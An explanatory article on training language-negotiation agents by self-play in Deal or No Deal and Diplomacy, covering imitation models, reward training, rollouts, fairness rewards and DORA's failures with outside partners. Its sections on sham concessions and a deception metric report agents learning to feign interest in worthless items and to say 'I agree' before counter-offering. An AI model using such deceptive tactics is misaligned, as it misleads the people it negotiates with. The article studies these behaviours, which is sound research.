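# Learning to negotiate in language through self-play, and filtering for behaviour that works with people

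## The games, and the two ways of learning to play them

In self-play training, a computer agent gets better at a game by playing repeatedly against copies of itself. This has produced very strong players of chess, Go and poker. Since 2017 researchers have also applied it to negotiation in ordinary language, where an agent has to talk a partner into a deal or an alliance. Most of this work uses either Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide a handful of objects, or Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances among seven players. More recently, large language models have practised haggling over prices. Messages that win points from a copy of the agent may confuse, mislead or annoy a person, which is a difficulty that chess doesn't have.

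*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two programs, Alice and Bob, had two books, one hat and three balls to divide. To Alice, each book was worth 1 point, the hat 2 and each ball 2. To Bob, the books were worth nothing, the hat 7 and each ball 1. Neither program had access to the other's values. Alice opened by asking for the balls, the hat and a book. Bob offered the balls and one book, which would have left Bob with the hat. Alice answered "i will take the balls and hat", and Bob replied "deal". Alice scored 8 and Bob scored 0, the same score Bob would have got by walking away.

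Alice had been trained to score points, while Bob had been trained only to imitate human negotiators, most of whom had reached an agreement. A flat demand works well against such a partner. A person in Bob's place has no reason to accept one, and in experiments with this game people often walked away from agents that would not compromise.

### Deal or No Deal

*Deal or No Deal* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) adapts its game from an older bargaining task. Two players see the same pool of five to seven items, always books, hats and balls. Each player also sees a private list of what each type of item is worth to them. The lists are random, except that the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, every item has value to at least one of them, and some items have value to both. The two players therefore can't both score 10.

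The two players then take turns chatting in free text. When one signals a deal, each separately enters the division they think they agreed on. If the entries match, each player scores the value of the items they receive; otherwise, both score zero. After ten turns, a player may also end the talks without a deal, and both again score zero.

Lewis and colleagues paid crowd workers to play the game with each other and collected 5,808 conversations, which became the standard training material for later work. The conversations were short, averaging 6.6 turns and 7.6 words per turn. About 80% ended in agreement, and the average score was 6.0.

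In this game, one player can sometimes gain without the other losing. Suppose that, starting from the division they reached, Alice gives Bob the hat in exchange for the two books. The hat and the pair of books are each worth 2 points to Alice, so her score stays at 8. Bob's score rises from 0 to 7, because the books are worth nothing to him and the hat is worth 7. A deal is *Pareto-optimal* if nobody can make it better for one side without making it worse for the other. Five of the 24 ways to divide this pool are Pareto-optimal. The table lists those five, along with the deal the programs struck and the one Bob had offered.

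| Alice receives | Bob receives | Alice's score | Bob's score | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything | nothing | 10 | 0 | yes |
| both books, three balls | hat | 8 | 7 | yes |
| both books, two balls | hat, one ball | 6 | 8 | yes |
| both books, one ball | hat, two balls | 4 | 9 | yes |
| both books | hat, three balls | 2 | 10 | yes |
| hat, three balls (the actual deal) | both books | 8 | 0 | no |
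| one book, three balls (Bob's offer) | one book, hat | 7 | 7 | no |

Pareto-optimality measures whether a deal wastes points, not whether it is fair. Giving Alice everything is Pareto-optimal, but Bob's 7–7 split is not, because Bob would have kept a book that was worth a point to Alice and nothing to him. People miss such improvements too, and only 77% of the deals that the crowd workers agreed on were Pareto-optimal.

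A game of this kind is a *mixed-motive game*, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Alice and Bob compete for the balls, which both of them value. They have no conflict over the books, and both do better if they discover this by talking. A good negotiator has to extract concessions, make them, and work out from the conversation which ones give up little value. Bob's one counter-offer, which gave up every ball and kept the hat, was a clue to what he valued.

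Game theory's usual notion of a solution, the *equilibrium*, is little help here. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In the last step of the game, each side enters a division. If the two entries match, a player who alone changes an entry produces a conflict and scores zero. All 24 divisions are therefore equilibria of that last step, whether the scores are 8–0 or 8–7. Which one the players reach depends on the talk before it and on what each expects the other to accept.

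### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a far larger game. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022), the paper that introduced the Diplomacy agent Cicero, sets out the rules. Seven players each control one European power in 1901 and fight over a map of 75 regions. Thirty-four of the regions are supply centres, and a player who gains 18 of them, a majority, wins outright. Each player begins with three or four centres and one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre. Players who gain centres can build more units, and players who lose centres must disband some.

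On a movement turn, each unit gets one order. It can hold its ground, move to a neighbouring region, or support another unit's hold or move, and a fleet can instead carry an army across water. All units are equally strong and only one fits in a region, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. The attack needs more support than the defence has, and the supporting unit may belong to another player. The game has no dice to break a deadlock. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) says this design ensures that nobody can win without help.

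Players look for that help in conversation. Before each movement turn, they talk privately in pairs about anything they like, including planned orders, truces, promises for next year and suspicions about a neighbour. Nothing they say is binding, and everyone submits orders at the same moment, so a player finds out whether an ally kept a promise only when the orders take effect. In Deal or No Deal, the division that both sides enter is the result, whereas an agreement in Diplomacy is only as reliable as the other player's intention to honour it, which the listener has to judge from messages and past moves.

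There is also a version without talk, which players call "no-press" or "gunboat". Players can then signal only through their orders, for instance by ordering a unit to support a neighbour's army as an offer of friendship. Researchers have used this version heavily because it lets them study cooperation with people separately from writing to them.

Few games end in an outright win. More often the survivors agree to a draw or the game reaches a fixed end date, and a scoring rule then divides the credit. Much of the research uses the *sum-of-squares* score. If player i holds C_i centres, that player's share is

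C_i² / (C_1² + C_2² + … + C_7²).

Suppose a game stops with the centres split 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0. The squares add up to 238. The leader gets 100/238, or 42%, despite holding only 29% of the centres. The player with 5 centres gets about 10.5%. Squaring therefore rewards a player for pulling ahead. An outright winner gets 100% and everyone else gets nothing. Since the seven shares always add up to 100%, the average share is 1/7, or 14.3%, and an agent that averages more than this has taken more than an equal share.

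*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls Diplomacy a seven-player zero-sum game, which is correct for the whole table because the total is fixed. In a two-player *zero-sum game*, such as chess, whatever one side gains the other loses. No two Diplomacy players are in that position. France and Germany can both grow at England's expense, and each may later profit by turning on the other, so their motives are mixed in the same sense as Alice's and Bob's.

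### Imitation, reward and self-play

Whatever the game, training produces a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in every situation. In Diplomacy, an action is a full set of orders for one player's units. For the agents in Deal or No Deal, an action is the next word.

One way to obtain a policy is *imitation*, also called behaviour cloning. Lewis and colleagues gave a neural network the contents of the pool and one player's values, and trained it to predict the recorded conversation word by word, followed by the final division. Each conversation served twice, once from each player's side. In symbols, if g stands for the pool and the values and x_t for the t-th word, training adjusts the network to make

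−Σ log p(x_t | x_0, …, x_{t−1}, g)

as small as possible, along with a similar term for the division. The sum is small when the network gives high probability to the words that people wrote. The result is an *imitation model*, a model trained only to predict what people said or did in recorded games. Bob was one. Such a model writes passable English and picks up human habits, good and bad, but nothing in its training depends on how many points the words earned.

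*Reinforcement learning*, or learning by reward, supplies that missing link. The agent plays, receives a score at the end, and training then makes the actions that led to good scores more probable. Lewis and colleagues started from the imitation model and gave each word that the agent produced a credit of

γ^(T−t) × (r − μ),

where r is the agent's score in that negotiation, μ is its average score so far, T is the length of the conversation and γ, which they set at 0.95, gives words near the end more weight. Say the average so far is 5 and Alice closes a deal for 8. The last step earns a credit of 3, each earlier step 5% less than the one after it, and Alice's words become likelier in similar situations. After a failed negotiation the credit starts from −5 and the same words become less likely. Two things are absent from the formula: the partner's score, and any measure of whether the words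 still read as English.

Reinforcement learning needs a great many games, and people are slow and expensive opponents. Self-play avoids this problem. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as agents interacting with copies or past versions of themselves. That definition covers two procedures that produce very different results in negotiation.

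In *fixed-partner self-play*, researchers train an imitation model, copy it, and then update only one copy for reward while the other stays frozen and stands in for a human partner. Alice was trained this way, with Bob as the frozen copy. The frozen copy keeps writing like the people in the records, however long training lasts, but it also never learns to resist a bad offer.

In *joint self-play*, training updates all the copies. The partner can then learn to resist the agent, which has to adapt to a partner that keeps changing. Lewis and colleagues tried this but abandoned it because the wording diverged from human language. Joint self-play has a strong justification in two-player zero-sum games, because suitable versions of it approach an equilibrium strategy that does not lose on average to any opponent. That guarantee no longer holds when players have to cooperate with people.

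### Three senses of "human-compatible"

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, who built Cicero, describe the aim as keeping the benefits of self-play while arriving at "human-compatible language and behavior". The phrase combines three properties: being *intelligible*, so that people can understand the agent's messages; being *fitted to conventions*, so that the agent follows the unwritten rules people play by; and being *acceptable in conduct*, so that people are willing to deal with it. A training method may produce one of these without the others.

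Failures of intelligibility are the easiest to see. In an exchange from Facebook's experiments, which Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reprints from The Atlantic, one bot kept repeating variants of "balls have zero to me to me to me" and the other answered with strings of "i" and "everything else". Newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, corrects this account, explaining that the researchers changed the set-up because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people. A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that such conversations sometimes still ended in successful deals, and that in other trials the bots kept to readable English but bargained badly.

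Conventions are harder to spot, because an agent can break them in good English. People say "Deal" to close a negotiation, but Lewis and colleagues found that one of their agents would open a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Conventions also matter without words. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues point out that a complex game may allow endless workable ways of cooperating, but people use only a few. In Diplomacy without talk, an agent that has settled on different signals while playing copies of itself may miss a human neighbour's offer of support and attack the only player ready to help.

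An agent's conduct can mislead its partner even when its messages are clear and conventional. Lewis and colleagues' agents sometimes asked for an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could give it up later as a sham concession. The messages were clear, and Facebook's announcement of the work, *Deal or no deal*, described the trick as one that people use regularly. How much deceit people will tolerate depends on the setting. Diplomacy players expect some, but a customer haggling with a shop's software may not. Points don't measure this tolerance, which is why Chawla and colleagues also asked their human players how satisfied they were with the outcome and how much they liked their opponent.

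## Practising against a frozen copy that imitates people

The first system trained for Deal or No Deal already showed that scoring well and behaving acceptably do not always go together. Lewis and colleagues' imitation model wrote fluent English but bargained poorly. In *Deal of No Deal?*, a talk about the project, Lewis said it "agrees too easily". When a partner wrote "I'll take everything", it might answer "Sounds good to me!" To make it bargain harder, the team tried self-play against a fixed partner and a form of planning that works with or without such training. Both made the agent much better at beating the imitation model, but the results with people were mixed. In 2023, Chawla and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the practice partner.

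### Training for points

In fixed-partner self-play, the learning copy negotiated with the frozen one, and its score fixed the credit for each of its words. An algorithm called REINFORCE turned those credits into changes to the network:

change in θ ∝ Σ R(x_t) × ∇ log p_θ(x_t | x_0, …, x_{t−1}, g)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and R(x_t) is the word's credit, γ^(T−t) × (r − μ). The gradient, ∇ log p_θ, is the direction to move θ to make the word x_t more likely. A positive credit moves θ in that direction, and a negative credit moves it the opposite way. The sum covers only the learner's own words.

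This method applies a single score to a whole conversation, so if the learner writes a garbled sentence in a negotiation that happens to end well, that sentence becomes more likely too. Freezing the partner keeps the partner's English fixed, but the learner's can still drift. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017), a follow-up on the same game, reports that a learner can earn a high reward with unreadable strings of words that were not in the frozen model's training data.

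Lewis and colleagues therefore kept training on the human conversations, making one imitation update on a batch of 16 examples after every four reward updates. The whole run took 4,086 practice negotiations. They measured the drift with *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts human text. It rose from 5.47 to 5.86, about 7%, and some of that may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. When Yarats and Lewis later asked people to rate the language of similar agents out of 5, the imitation model got 3.56 and the reward-trained one 3.52. The agents stayed intelligible, so their problems with people had other causes.

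### Simulating the rest of the conversation

The planning method, *dialogue rollouts*, changes how the agent picks a message without changing the network. An imitation model sends replies that people would be likely to send, which are often poor. There are only a few ways to say yes but many ways to word a counter-offer, so an acceptance tends to be the more probable message even when a counter-offer would earn more.

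With rollouts, the agent first writes 10 candidate messages. For each one it then simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both players' lines. It can do this because imitation training taught the network to predict the words of both sides. Each candidate u gets the value

R(u) = average of r(o) × p(o | conversation),

where o is the division that the network reads off a finished simulation, r(o) is what the agent would score from it, and p is the probability that the network gives to that division. The factor p marks down conversations that end in confusion about who gets what, since mismatched entries score zero. The agent sends the candidate with the highest value.

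The 2017 preprint by Lewis and colleagues illustrates this with a partner who offers the agent one book and wants everything else. If the agent replies "Great deal, thanks!", both simulated endings give it 1 point. If it refuses and demands all three hats, the simulated partner agrees in one ending, which gives the agent 9 points, and offers two hats in the other, which gives it 6. Refusing averages 7.5 points and accepting averages 1, so the agent refuses.

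Rollouts depend on the simulated partner giving in about as often as a real person would. That partner is the imitation model or a model trained from it, so rollouts share a weakness with fixed-partner self-play. In both, the value assigned to a demand depends on how an imitation of people responds to it.

### Results against the model and against people

Lewis and colleagues tested four agents on new pools of items, first against the imitation model and then against crowd workers. They told the workers that the other player was a person, and few seemed to notice that it wasn't.

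| Agent | Opponent | Points, all talks (agent–opponent) | Points, agreed deals only | Agreement rate | Pareto-optimal deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | imitation model | 5.4–5.5 | 6.2–6.2 | 87.9% | 49.6% |
| Reward-trained | imitation model | 7.1–4.2 | 7.9–4.7 | 89.9% | 58.6% |
| Imitation with rollouts | imitation model | 7.3–5.1 | 7.9–5.5 | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| Reward-trained with rollouts | imitation model | 8.3–4.2 | 8.8–4.5 | 94.4% | 74.8% |
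| Imitation model | people | 4.7–5.8 | 6.2–7.6 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Reward-trained | people | 4.3–5.0 | 6.4–7.5 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Imitation with rollouts | people | 5.2–5.4 | 7.1–7.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| Reward-trained with rollouts | people | 4.6–4.2 | 8.0–7.1 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

Against the imitation model, the agents that took more also closed more deals, so demanding more appeared to have no downside. Against people, it lost them many deals. The agent with both reward training and rollouts averaged 8.0 points in the deals it made, but it failed to reach a deal in 43% of its negotiations.

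The paper's introduction claims that agents trained by reinforcement learning "outperform their supervised counterparts in negotiations with humans". The table contradicts this for average points with failures counted as zero, the quantity that the training maximised. The reward-trained agent scored 4.3 against people, and the imitation model scored 4.7. Adding rollouts raised the reward-trained agent's score to 4.6, which is still lower. Only the imitation model with rollouts and no reward training clearly beat plain imitation, scoring 5.2.

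The claim does hold on two other measures. If failed talks are left out, the reward-trained agent leads the imitation agent by 6.4 to 6.2. It also does better on the margin over its human partner, which Lewis charted in the talk as −1.1 for imitation, −0.7 after reward training, −0.2 for imitation with rollouts and +0.4 for reward training with rollouts. Facebook used a similar measure when it announced that its best agent matched human negotiators, getting better deals about as often as worse ones. But an agent can improve its margin by lowering its partner's score more than its own, which is a poor result in a game where both sides can gain. Reward training did this, lowering the agent's average by 0.4 and the person's by 0.8.

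A later experiment gives the claim more support. Yarats and Lewis ran 1,415 conversations in which people negotiated with one of six agents or with another person. An imitation model much like the 2017 one scored 5.30, and the same model scored 6.01 after reward training. With rollouts instead of reward training, it scored 6.99, above the 6.64 that people averaged with each other. Yarats and Lewis give one score per agent and no agreement rates, so the higher scores might come from better deals, fewer failed negotiations or both. Lewis had also warned in the talk that reinforcement learning was sensitive to its settings. Together, the two experiments suggest that practising against a frozen imitator can improve an agent's results with people, but not reliably, and that the agent's score against the imitator doesn't show whether those results have improved.

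In one failed negotiation that Lewis presented, the agent wrote "I will take the balls and hat" four times in a row. The person explained that they needed at least two balls and the book, asked "Are you reading what I am saying ?", and left. Yarats and Lewis found that an agent trained by the 2017 method sent the same message more than once in 12% of its conversations, compared with 1% for an agent whose reward updates could change only what it chose to propose, not how it worded its messages.

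The habit of saying "I agree" and then making a counter-offer also came from the practice partner. In the human records, messages that begin with "I agree" usually come at the end of a negotiation, and the other side rarely reopens the bargaining. Lewis and colleagues suggest that an agent which plans with a model of those records will therefore predict that this opening will get its offer accepted. Yarats and Lewis saw the habit only in agents that used rollouts, and noted that it worked on their models.

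### Sham concessions

Lewis and colleagues also found many cases of the feigned interest in worthless items that Facebook publicised. In one conversation, an agent with both reward training and rollouts negotiated with a person over four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the agent, and the other items were worth nothing to it. The agent first offered the ball in exchange for everything else, and the person refused. It then asked for only the hats, so it could give up the books as though it were compromising. The person accepted. The agent scored 10, the maximum, and the person scored 6.

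The person wasn't candid either. They rejected the first offer by saying the ball would get them nothing, when it was worth 2 points to them.

Lewis and colleagues write that their agents "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to, and they describe deceit as a skill that requires forming hypotheses about another's beliefs. But the agents could learn the tactic without representing what their partner believes. If large opening claims followed by a retreat tend to score well against the frozen partner, reward updates will make those openings more common. Rollouts also make misleading messages more common. The people in the records were mostly honest, so the imitation model gives such messages a low probability, but the agent can still choose one because it ranks candidates by simulated points. Lewis and colleagues do not count these cases, so it is hard to say whether the agents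 misled their partners more than people do.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, have since put numbers on deception in this game. Their measure, belief misalignment, asks how much further from the truth a listener ends up:

(‖φ − b_end‖ − ‖φ − b_start‖) / n

Here φ is the list of true facts, b_start and b_end are the listener's beliefs about those facts before and after the conversation, and n is the number of messages from the speaker. A language model played the listener and reported these beliefs. Across four tasks, this measure had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of deceptiveness, higher than any of the four alternative measures.

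Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled the measure to run from 0 to 1. Eight language models that were not told to deceive averaged about 0.30 on Deal or No Deal, the lowest of the four tasks, and between 0.40 and 0.53 on the others. The researchers attribute the low score to weak play, since most of the models bargained badly and answered literally. The models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, so the result is weak evidence about stronger ones. Several of the tested models became much more misleading in Deal or No Deal when told to deceive.

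Abdulhai and colleagues also trained a small Llama model to avoid deception, in a task where a seller tries to persuade a buyer, again played by a language model, to view a house. When the reward included a penalty for misleading the buyer, the model scored 0.11 on belief misalignment, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. Its task score was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, but they don't consider that loss significant.

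### The over-agreeable partner

Chawla and colleagues argue that the usual procedure is fundamentally flawed because of the data the frozen partner learns from. About 80% of the recorded negotiations end in agreement, so the partner learns to accept almost any terms, as Bob did when Alice took 8 points and left him with 0. An agent that practises with Bob is rewarded for making demands and almost never meets a partner who walks away, so it has no opportunity to learn why concessions are useful.

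The remaining 20% of the records gave the imitation model little chance to learn to refuse. Some of those negotiations failed because of mismatched entries rather than refusals. The rules also let people give up only after ten turns, and the average conversation lasted 6.6, so the records contain few examples of someone leaving early over a bad offer. Imitation training also doesn't penalise the model for accepting a bad offer.

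Chawla and colleagues found further evidence by having the standard agent, which was trained against the imitation model to earn points for itself, negotiate with a copy of itself. In one such conversation the pool was a book, two hats and two balls. Each hat was worth 3 points to the first copy and each ball 3 to the second, so the first could easily have taken the hats and the second the balls, for 6 points each. That would have left only the book, worth 2 to either of them, to settle. Both copies kept asking for more until they hit the limit of 20 messages, and both scored zero. The published version of the study reports that, over 388 of these negotiations, the two copies earned an average of 2.17 points between them. They averaged 12.7 when they reached a deal, so only about one negotiation in six ended in one.

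### A fairness reward and a tougher partner

The first remedy Chawla and colleagues tried was to change the reward. They borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 to explain why people in bargaining experiments don't behave as if they cared only about their own takings:

U_i = x_i − a(x_j − x_i) when the partner has more points,

U_i = x_i − b(x_i − x_j) when the agent has more.

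The agent's points are x_i and its partner's are x_j. The number a sets how much reward the agent loses for being behind, and b sets how much it loses for being ahead. With a = b = 0, the reward is the agent's own score, and Chawla and colleagues call this setting *selfish*. Their *fair* setting is a = b = 0.75.

Under the selfish reward, a deal that gives Alice 8 is equally good whether Bob gets 0 or 7. Under the fair reward, the 8–0 deal is worth 8 − 0.75 × 8 = 2, the 8–7 deal is worth 7.25, and an even 7–7 split is worth 7. Whenever the agent is ahead, the formula simplifies to 0.25x_i + 0.75x_j, so an extra point for the partner counts three times as much as an extra point for the agent.

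Under the fair reward, an agent is sometimes better off making no deal. Failed talks are worth 0, and a deal is worth less than 0 if the partner gets more than about 2.3 times the agent's points. For example, a deal that gives the agent 3 points and the partner 8 is worth −0.75. Calculating the reward requires the partner's score, which is available in a simulation because the software holds both lists of values. With a person, the agent has to rely on what it learned in training about which offers suit which partners.

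In their other remedy, Chawla and colleagues kept the selfish reward but changed the practice partner. They trained the standard agent, froze it, and had a new learner practise against it. The frozen agent does not accept every offer, so if the learner just repeats its demands, the negotiation reaches 20 messages and the learner scores zero. That score is below average, so training makes the demands less likely. The reward doesn't include the partner's interests, so the learner has to discover that it must concede something to score any points.

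There were six agents, one for each combination of reward (selfish or fair) and frozen partner (the imitation model, a selfish agent or a fair agent). Each agent practised in nearly 16,000 negotiations. The selfish and fair partners were the two agents that had practised against the imitation model.

### The test with people

The study collected 583 conversations on the crowdsourcing site Prolific, between 90 and 103 per agent. Each person took part once and could leave after a single turn. "Points" is one player's average score out of 10, and "joint" is the sum for both players.

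| Reward | Practice partner | Agent, all talks | Person, all talks | Joint, all talks | Agent, deals only | Person, deals only | Joint, deals only | Walk-aways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fair | imitation | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 6.32 | 6.03 | 12.35 | 5.2% |
| fair | fair | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6.43 | 6.24 | 12.67 | 6.0% |
| fair | selfish | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 6.12 | 5.89 | 12.01 | 5.2% |
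| selfish | imitation (the standard agent) | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 6.96 | 5.86 | 12.82 | 19.8% |
| selfish | fair | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 6.88 | 6.07 | 12.96 | 24.4% |
| selfish | selfish | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 6.54 | 6.85 | 13.39 | 9.7% |

The agents' own points did not differ significantly, but people's did. People who negotiated with an agent with the fair reward averaged 5.73 points, compared with 5.16 for those who negotiated with a selfish one (p = 0.03). Joint points were also higher with the fair agents, at 11.67 compared with 10.72 (p = 0.02). The effect of the reward on people's points depended on the agent's practice partner (p = 0.005), because people scored about as well with the selfish agent that had a selfish practice partner as they did with the fair agents.

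Walk-aways follow the same pattern. Among the selfish agents, the practice partner made a significant difference (p = 0.02). The one that practised against a selfish agent lost 9.7% of its talks to walk-aways, about half the standard agent's rate. Among the fair agents, the partner made no significant difference. The selfish agent that practised with a fair one had the highest rate, 24.4%. That fits the diagnosis, since a fair partner concedes a lot. In simulation, the selfish agent averaged 8.4 points and its fair partner 4.7.

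In completed deals, the selfish agents' hard bargaining earned them significantly more than the fair agents earned, 6.79 against 6.28 (p = 0.03), but their failed negotiations cancelled this gain.

The selfish agent with the selfish partner clearly improved on the standard agent, without any instruction to care about the partner. Whether it beats an agent with the fair reward is uncertain, because its joint score of 12.09 is only 0.18 above that of the best fair agent, and the standard errors on those two figures are 0.48 and 0.43. Chawla and colleagues single it out as superior to the rest and compare it to Adam Smith's invisible hand, which is a stronger claim than the table supports.

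The two remedies seem to produce agents that bargain differently. Conversations with the fair agents averaged 4.4 to 4.9 messages, compared with 6.3 for the selfish agent with the selfish partner and 8.7 for the standard agent. In one short conversation, the hat was worth 8 points to the person and the books were worth nothing, but the person proposed to take the hat and two of the three books. Each book was worth 2 points to the fair agent, yet it replied "deal" and scored 4 to the person's 8. With those two books, it would have scored 8 as well. The fair reward can therefore bring back some of the old readiness to accept offers.

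The selfish agent that practised with the selfish partner haggled, and sometimes found a better division that way. In the example Chawla and colleagues highlight, the person valued only the single book, worth 10 points. The agent first asked for the ball and the book. After the person objected, it proposed taking the ball and two of the three hats, and the person agreed. The agent scored 7 and the person 10. Even this deal wasn't Pareto-optimal, because the person got the third hat, which was worth nothing to them.

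People's opinions of the agents favoured the fair reward more strongly than the points did. On a five-point scale, people rated their satisfaction with the outcome at 4.2 to 4.3 for the fair agents, 3.6 for the standard agent and 4.0 for the selfish agent with the selfish partner. They rated how much they liked their opponent at 3.8 to 3.9, 2.9 and 3.5 respectively. The overall difference between fair and selfish agents was statistically significant on both questions (p < 0.0001). That difference may matter more than a fraction of a point if an agent has to deal with the same person again.

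The study shows that both remedies improve on standard fixed-partner self-play. But it did not test the plain imitation model with people, so it does not show that either remedy beats imitation, the comparison that went badly in 2017.

The walk-away rates also can't be compared with the 2017 agreement rates, because the two studies treated mismatched entries differently. In nearly 30% of Chawla and colleagues' conversations, the agent's final entry did not match the person's, mostly because one of them had made a mistake. Chawla and colleagues read these conversations and restored the deal that the players had evidently reached, whereas Lewis and colleagues counted a mismatch as a failure. This may partly explain why much the same method produced agreement in 67% of talks in 2017 and 80% in 2023. It also suggests that some of the 2017 failures were clerical errors rather than people losing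 patience.

### Better imitations of people

Chawla and colleagues thought an agent might prepare best by practising with varied partners, so that it could learn when to press and when to yield. They tried this, but training became unstable once the partner was no longer fixed, and Lewis and colleagues had already seen the wording deteriorate when both copies learned. Most researchers have therefore kept the partner frozen. The same arrangement is now used with large language models, which learn to haggle against a frozen seller, and with assistants, which practise on simulated users.

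*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that an agent can still overfit to its simulated partner and fail when conditions change. Its remedy is a practice partner fine-tuned on messages that people wrote, which is close to the 2017 starting point.

*MIMESIS* (2026) reports that ordinary language models make poor stand-ins for people because they substantially distort how difficult the interaction is, and that copying the way people write is not enough to fix this. Its simulator learns from human conversations and is then trained further to show 13 realistic patterns of behaviour at suitable moments. This goes beyond imitation, much as Chawla and colleagues' tougher partner did. Across eight environments, agents that practised with a frozen copy of the simulator outperformed agents that practised with GPT-5.5 when tested with each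 of nine unfamiliar user models. Those nine were also simulated users, so the comparison doesn't show how the agents would do with people.

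## Why agents trained only with each other fail with people

A learner with a frozen practice partner adapts to a fixed imitation of people, including its faults. In the self-play programs that mastered chess and poker, by contrast, every copy kept learning, so each always faced an opponent about as good as itself. The resulting players beat people they had never trained with. But when researchers used this joint self-play for Diplomacy and for conversation, the agents did well with each other but badly with outsiders.

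### A guarantee that depends on the game

Take a two-player zero-sum game that is finite, meaning that each player has a limited number of strategies. Let A_ij be what the first player wins, and the second loses, when they use strategies i and j. Both may randomise, with probabilities p_i and q_j. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

max_p min_q Σ p_i q_j A_ij = min_q max_p Σ p_i q_j A_ij = v.

The left side is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee, whatever the second player does. The middle is the lowest average payoff the second player can hold the first player to. The two are equal, and v, the value of the game, is the amount they share. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0, and a player guarantees it by choosing each option with probability one third.

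In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least v, the game's value for that player's side, on average against any opponent, so it does not matter that the agent learned it from copies of itself. It also does not matter which equilibrium the training found, because each player's strategy keeps its guarantee whatever the other player does. An agent that plays equilibrium strategies and takes each side equally often cannot lose on average.

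Several self-play procedures approach such a strategy. In *regret matching*, the program calculates after each practice round how much more each action would have earned than its current mix of actions, and adds the difference to a running total for that action. It then picks its next action with probability proportional to the positive totals. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of its choices approaches an equilibrium strategy. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, point out that in general the procedure guarantees only a weaker result called a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player would have gained by sticking to a single action throughout, given how everyone played over the whole run. This guarantee applies to players who learned together and doesn't extend to games with strangers.

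A small example from Diplomacy shows what goes wrong when players need each other. France and Germany want to attack a common enemy, which has one unit in a northern region and one in a southern region. France must choose which unit to attack, and Germany must choose which attack to support. The attack succeeds, with two units against one, only if they choose the same target. The table lists France's gain first, then Germany's.

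| | Germany supports the northern attack | Germany supports the southern attack |
|---|---|---|
| France attacks north | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| France attacks south | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players choosing north is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing south, because a player who switched alone would ruin the attack. Suppose one group of agents trains together and settles on north, while another settles on south. Each group gets the maximum score in its own games. If a French player from one group meets a German player from the other, both get nothing, even though each is playing its half of an equilibrium.

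France can guarantee itself an average of 0.5 by tossing a coin, whatever Germany does, and no other strategy guarantees as much. But a French player who knows the local convention earns 1. To do well, an agent has to know what its partners expect, and it can't learn that from copies of itself.

### DORA

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters in a version of Diplomacy where players can't talk. Their agent, DORA, learned from joint self-play, with no human games.

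DORA has one network that estimates how well each player will do from a given position and another that proposes orders. On each turn it lists a few proposals for every player and uses regret matching to approximate an equilibrium among them. Training then moves the estimates towards the value of that equilibrium and the proposals towards the orders most likely under it. A player can have more than 10^20 possible sets of orders, so the list may omit good ones. DORA therefore alters the orders of neighbouring units in its best proposals, and adds an altered version to the list if it does better against the current equilibrium.

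The researchers first trained DORA on a popular two-player version, France against Austria, which uses the same map and rules. DORA played 26 games against top players of this version, who could practise against it beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, usually the harder side, for an average of 87%. After a statistical adjustment to reduce the effect of luck, the average was 78%. This is superhuman play but not a true equilibrium, since a program trained specifically to exploit DORA beat it 90.5% of the time. The convergence proof covers an idealised version of the algorithm without neural networks or sampling.

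For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA again from scratch and compared it with SearchBot, an agent that Gray and colleagues had built. SearchBot starts from an imitation model trained on 46,148 human games. It considers only orders that this model finds likely, approximates an equilibrium among them for the current turn, and assumes that everyone will play like the imitation model afterwards. In 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, SearchBot's average score was 26.6%, well above the equal share of 14.3%, and it ranked 17th of 901 players. Equilibrium search can therefore work well with people if the orders it considers and its predictions of later play come from a model trained on human games.

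Each test put one agent in a game with six copies of another. The human-started agent in the table used essentially the same self-play method as DORA, but started from networks trained on human games.

| Lone agent | Six opponents | Lone agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
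| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-started agent | 0.5% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
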